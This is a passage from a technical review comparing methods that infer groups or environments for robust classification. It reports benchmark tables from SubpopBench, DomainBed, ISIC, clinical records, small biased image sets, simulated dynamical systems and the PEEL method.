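| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 69.6% |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1% | 83.5% | 72.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
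| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute, class | 41.7% | 50.2% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2% | 62.9% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class | 80.4% | 65.6% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| NICO++ (photographs) | Attribute, class, generalization | 35.0% | 27.8% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4% | 48.2% | 57.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
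| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute | 68.6% | 68.0% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetBG | Generalization | 76.8% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (photographs) | Generalization | 27.7% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| Average | | 59.9% | 57.8% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 66.1% |

JTT's average is only 0.2 points above ERM's, but its effect ranges from a gain of 18.7 points on CheXpert to a loss of 12.2 on CivilComments. Even the gain on CheXpert may have little to do with finding groups, because sampling the two classes equally often reaches 74.3% there. LfF does better than ERM on two datasets, matches it on one and does worse on nine.

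CRT gains an average of 8.8 points over ERM on the eight datasets with a spurious correlation or class imbalance, but 0.8 on the other four, where JTT is about one point worse than ERM. Yang and colleagues conclude that progress has been limited to spurious correlations and class imbalance. Balancing the data while the network learns its features, rather than when it fits the classifier, improved results under attribute imbalance by 1.1 points, but nothing Yang and colleagues tried helped with attribute generalization. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so it can't supply an attribute value that no training example has.

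SubpopBench's 20 algorithms do not include EIIL, GEORGE or XRM, so it provides no direct evidence about them. It does provide a demanding baseline, since a method that infers groups should at least beat CRT, which needs only class labels.

### Domains that training never included

DomainBed tests for invariance by training a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created it, found in 2020 that no method consistently beat carefully tuned ERM.

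Pezeshki and colleagues used five of its datasets to compare ERM with CORAL, a method that trains the network to produce features with similar statistics in every environment. They gave CORAL either the human domains or XRM's two inferred environments. They tried ten combinations of settings for each test domain. The table shows accuracy averaged over the test domains, with accuracy on the worst domain in brackets.

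| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, human domains | CORAL, XRM's environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0% (64.9%) | 77.9% (65.0%) | 77.7% (66.2%) |
| PACS | 83.4% (72.6%) | 85.0% (77.7%) | 83.8% (77.3%) |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% (52.3%) | 67.7% (53.6%) | 67.0% (53.9%) |
| TerraIncognita | 47.0% (34.6%) | 48.5% (37.2%) | 49.6% (38.0%) |
| DomainNet | 31.7% (9.3%) | 42.0% (13.3%) | 35.9% (11.6%) |
| Average | 61.1% (46.7%) | 64.2% (49.3%) | 62.8% (49.4%) |

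XRM recovers a little over half of the gain in average accuracy that human-labeled domains bring over plain training, and it matches their accuracy on the worst domain. This is a better result for inferred environments than SubpopBench's figures for JTT and LfF, but the gains are small. DomainNet accounts for two thirds of the average gain from human-labeled domains and half of XRM's. Without DomainNet, average accuracy is 68.5% for plain training, 69.8% with human-labeled domains and 69.5% with XRM.

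Part of the DomainNet gain may come from larger batches rather than from how the data are split. DomainBed's training code draws one batch from every environment at each step. On DomainNet, CORAL with five human training domains may therefore train on five times as many images per step as ERM on one pool, and CORAL with XRM's environments on twice as many. Accuracy rises in the same order, from ERM to XRM's environments to the human domains. An ERM run with larger batches would show whether batch size explains part of the gain.

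The split does seem to matter on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on the worst domain was 77.3% with XRM's environments and 71.6% with two random ones, slightly below ERM. XRM's gain over ERM comes from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.2%. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on both art and cartoons.

XRM's environments differ greatly from the human-labeled ones. With photographs held out, XRM put 97% of the art images of houses in one environment and all sketches of houses in the other, which is close to a human split. But it put every dog image in the same environment, whatever its style. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the aim is to find a useful split, not to recover the original one. However, XRM did not split the dogs at all, so the gain must come from the other classes.

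### Medical images and records

Results on ISIC, a skin-lesion dataset in which a coloured patch marks many of the benign lesions, suggest that the gains on real data may be small. Garg and colleagues compared nine methods on it by AUC. The last column covers only the lesions that needed a biopsy, which are the hardest to classify.

| Method | All lesions | Lesions without a patch | Biopsied lesions |
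|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| JTT | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| EIIL | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.877 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| DFR | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| Neural classification tree | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |

The best method is 0.005 ahead of ERM on the biopsied lesions, and JTT is 0.048 behind. The tree found the shortcut, because its "easy" branch for benign lesions contained 99.7% of those with a patch. Knowing which lesions have a patch doesn't help much, since GroupDRO with the true groups doesn't improve on ERM either. The ERM model probably learned what it could about the lesions themselves, and the biopsied ones are difficult for other reasons.

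Patient records have no planted feature, and the relevant groups are combinations of age, sex and race. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested several methods without group labels on GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records. JTT and AFR did substantially worse than ERM on GRACE.

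Their own method, MARLA, begins like AFR, with an ERM model trained on 80% of the training data and extra weight on the examples in the other 20% that this model handles poorly. AFR then refits the whole last layer. MARLA instead finds the $k$ directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's output that depends only on those directions. The corrected output is

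$$f_{\text{MARLA}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the ERM output, $e(x)$ the features, $V_k$ the chosen directions, and $A$ the only part that is trained. With $A = 0$ this is the ERM model, so the method starts from plain training and departs from it only in a few directions.

MARLA raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on GRACE and by 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV. The gain was smaller on GRACE because ERM's worst-group accuracy was already 93.3%, close to its average of 95.1%. On MIMIC-IV, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 72.1% and its average was 80.0%.

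Gourabathina and colleagues also point out that optimizing for known groups can harm others. Suppose there are two groups and only one is known during training. ERM has the lowest average loss of any available model, so a model with a lower loss on the known group must have a higher loss on the other. They extend this to more groups: for at least one group, leaving it out of the GroupDRO objective either allows a solution that is worse than ERM on that group, or makes ERM itself a solution. A split based on one shortcut therefore offers no protection to groups that the shortcut does not define, although not every omitted group necessarily suffers.

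### Very small minority groups

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tests correction methods on small, heavily biased image datasets. Most datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in the rarest groups. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it.

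They got group labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the image regions behind each prediction, links similar heatmaps in a graph and looks for clusters. Clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing what the spurious feature was. Even so, they obtained usable labels for only five of nine dataset versions.

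The inferred labels were nearly perfect when the spurious feature was background brightness. In a version of CelebA where a watermark's opacity is linked to smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group with 10 members, but only six of those 30 images belonged there. On other datasets it found unexpected features, such as a black bar across a few tissue slides, or the background colour of celebrity photographs when the intended feature was gender.

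The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, with true labels and with labels from SpRAy. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, true | DFR, SpRAy | GroupDRO, true | GroupDRO, SpRAy | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 91.5% |
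| Smiling, with watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides from two hospitals | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 83.9% |

On the two medical datasets, GroupDRO gains 5.6 and 6.7 points over ERM with true labels, but only 1.6 and 1.0 points with SpRAy's labels. DFR's gain on these datasets also shrinks by about two thirds when SpRAy's labels replace the true ones. On the artificial datasets, GroupDRO sometimes does better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, which is probably noise. When a group has two validation images, a single image changes its accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5, so choosing among models is close to guesswork.

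DFR was at a further disadvantage because it had to refit on images the network had already trained on. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly before refitting began, so there was almost nothing to learn from them.

CFKD does best on four of the five, but it draws on a different source of knowledge. It edits each image until the model changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a second network trained on balanced data, which someone without group labels would not have.

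### Simulated physical systems

Environment inference works much better in a setting where the environments directly affect the quantity to be predicted. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. Each environment follows the same type of equation with different constants. The data consist of trajectories, with no record of which constants produced each one.

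Their method, DynaInfer, builds on models with a shared part $\theta$ and a separate part $\phi_e$ for each environment $e$. It starts with untrained networks and alternates between two steps. First, it assigns each trajectory $x^i$ to the environment whose network predicts its changes best:

$$\hat e_i = \arg\min_{e} \int \left\| \frac{dx^i_t}{dt} - h(x^i_t; \theta, \phi_e) \right\|^2 dt$$

The method then retrains the networks on the new assignment. This works like k-means clustering, with networks in place of cluster centres. Liu, He and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises from one round to the next, though this does not guarantee that the method finds the true environments.

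The table shows mean squared error on new trajectories from the training environments, using LEADS, one of the models that they combined with DynaInfer.

| System | All in one environment | One environment per trajectory | DynaInfer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.0741 | 0.00049 | 0.00008 | 0.00007 |
| Chemical reaction | 0.0096 | 0.00165 | 0.00004 | 0.00013 |
| Fluid flow | 0.0671 | 0.0411 | 0.0071 | 0.0066 |

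Training on pooled data gives errors 9 to more than 900 times as large as DynaInfer's, which are close to or lower than those from training with the true labels. With another base model, however, DynaInfer's error on the predator-prey system was about six times the error with true labels. DynaInfer does best when the user guesses the right number of environments, but guessing too many does little harm.

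DynaInfer's success on simulations doesn't carry over to Waterbirds. Its models keep a separate part for each environment and use the start of a new trajectory to choose among them, so it doesn't have to decide which feature is invariant. A wrong assignment also raises its prediction error, whereas nothing in the training data reveals a wrong split on CMNIST or on the graph datasets where two different invariant subgraphs can explain the same pooled data. The simulations also satisfy the method's main assumption by construction, since every trajectory comes from one of a few fixed environments.

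### Large pretrained models

The evidence on large pretrained models is mostly indirect. XRM and MARLA were tested on image features from ResNet-50 and on BERT, a language model from 2018. The neural classification trees were tested on ResNet-50 and smaller networks. These results provide little evidence about inferred groups in current vision-language or language models.

Better pretraining raises the baseline. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual ImageNet pretraining with a larger version of ImageNet, and then with the still larger SWAG collection, worst-group performance rose consistently at each step. This leaves less room for inferred groups to improve performance, but it doesn't show whether they would still help when combined with the better features.

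Large models can also find the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) starts, like JTT, from examples that a first model gets wrong or nearly wrong, but uses them to describe the shortcut instead of forming a training group. A vision-language model captions these images and those the first model classifies most confidently. A language model uses the differences between the two sets of captions to guess possible shortcuts, such as the background. An image editor then changes the suspected feature, and a validator model checks that the class is still the same. If the edits change the first model's output more than comparable harmless edits do, the method, PEEL, trains on the edited images.

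When Alavi supplied exact versions of the possible edits, PEEL beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. With automatically generated edits, it beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. Much of its success therefore depends on already having the right edits.

Alavi also analyses datasets with several shortcuts where the edits cover only some of them. In a simplified linear model, each feature that agrees with the label with probability $u$ has a strength of $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, and the side with the greater total strength decides the prediction. If the right feature agrees with the label 85% of the time and two shortcuts agree 90% and 80% of the time, their strengths are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39.

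| Test images | No edits | Edits remove the weaker shortcut | Edits remove the stronger shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger shortcut misleads | 1.73 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.92, right | 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47, wrong | 1.73 + 1.39 = 3.12, right |
| Only the weaker shortcut misleads | 1.73 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 2.54, right | 1.73 + 2.20 = 3.93, right | 1.73 − 1.39 = 0.34, right |
| Both mislead | 1.73 − 2.20 − 1.39 = −1.86, wrong | 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47, wrong | 1.73 − 1.39 = 0.34, right |

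Removing only the weaker shortcut makes predictions worse for one group, because that shortcut had been helping to outweigh the stronger one. Removing only the stronger one is enough to classify every group correctly. An inferred split that exposes one shortcut and leaves another in place could also make predictions worse for a group, although Alavi's proof covers only edits.

Validator errors can undo the gain. In this example, with the stronger shortcut removed, the model still classifies every group correctly as long as fewer than about 7% of the accepted edits have mistakenly changed the class. If the training data contain no exceptions to the remaining shortcut, a single wrong edit can make a linear model ignore the right feature. In Alavi's simulation, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.
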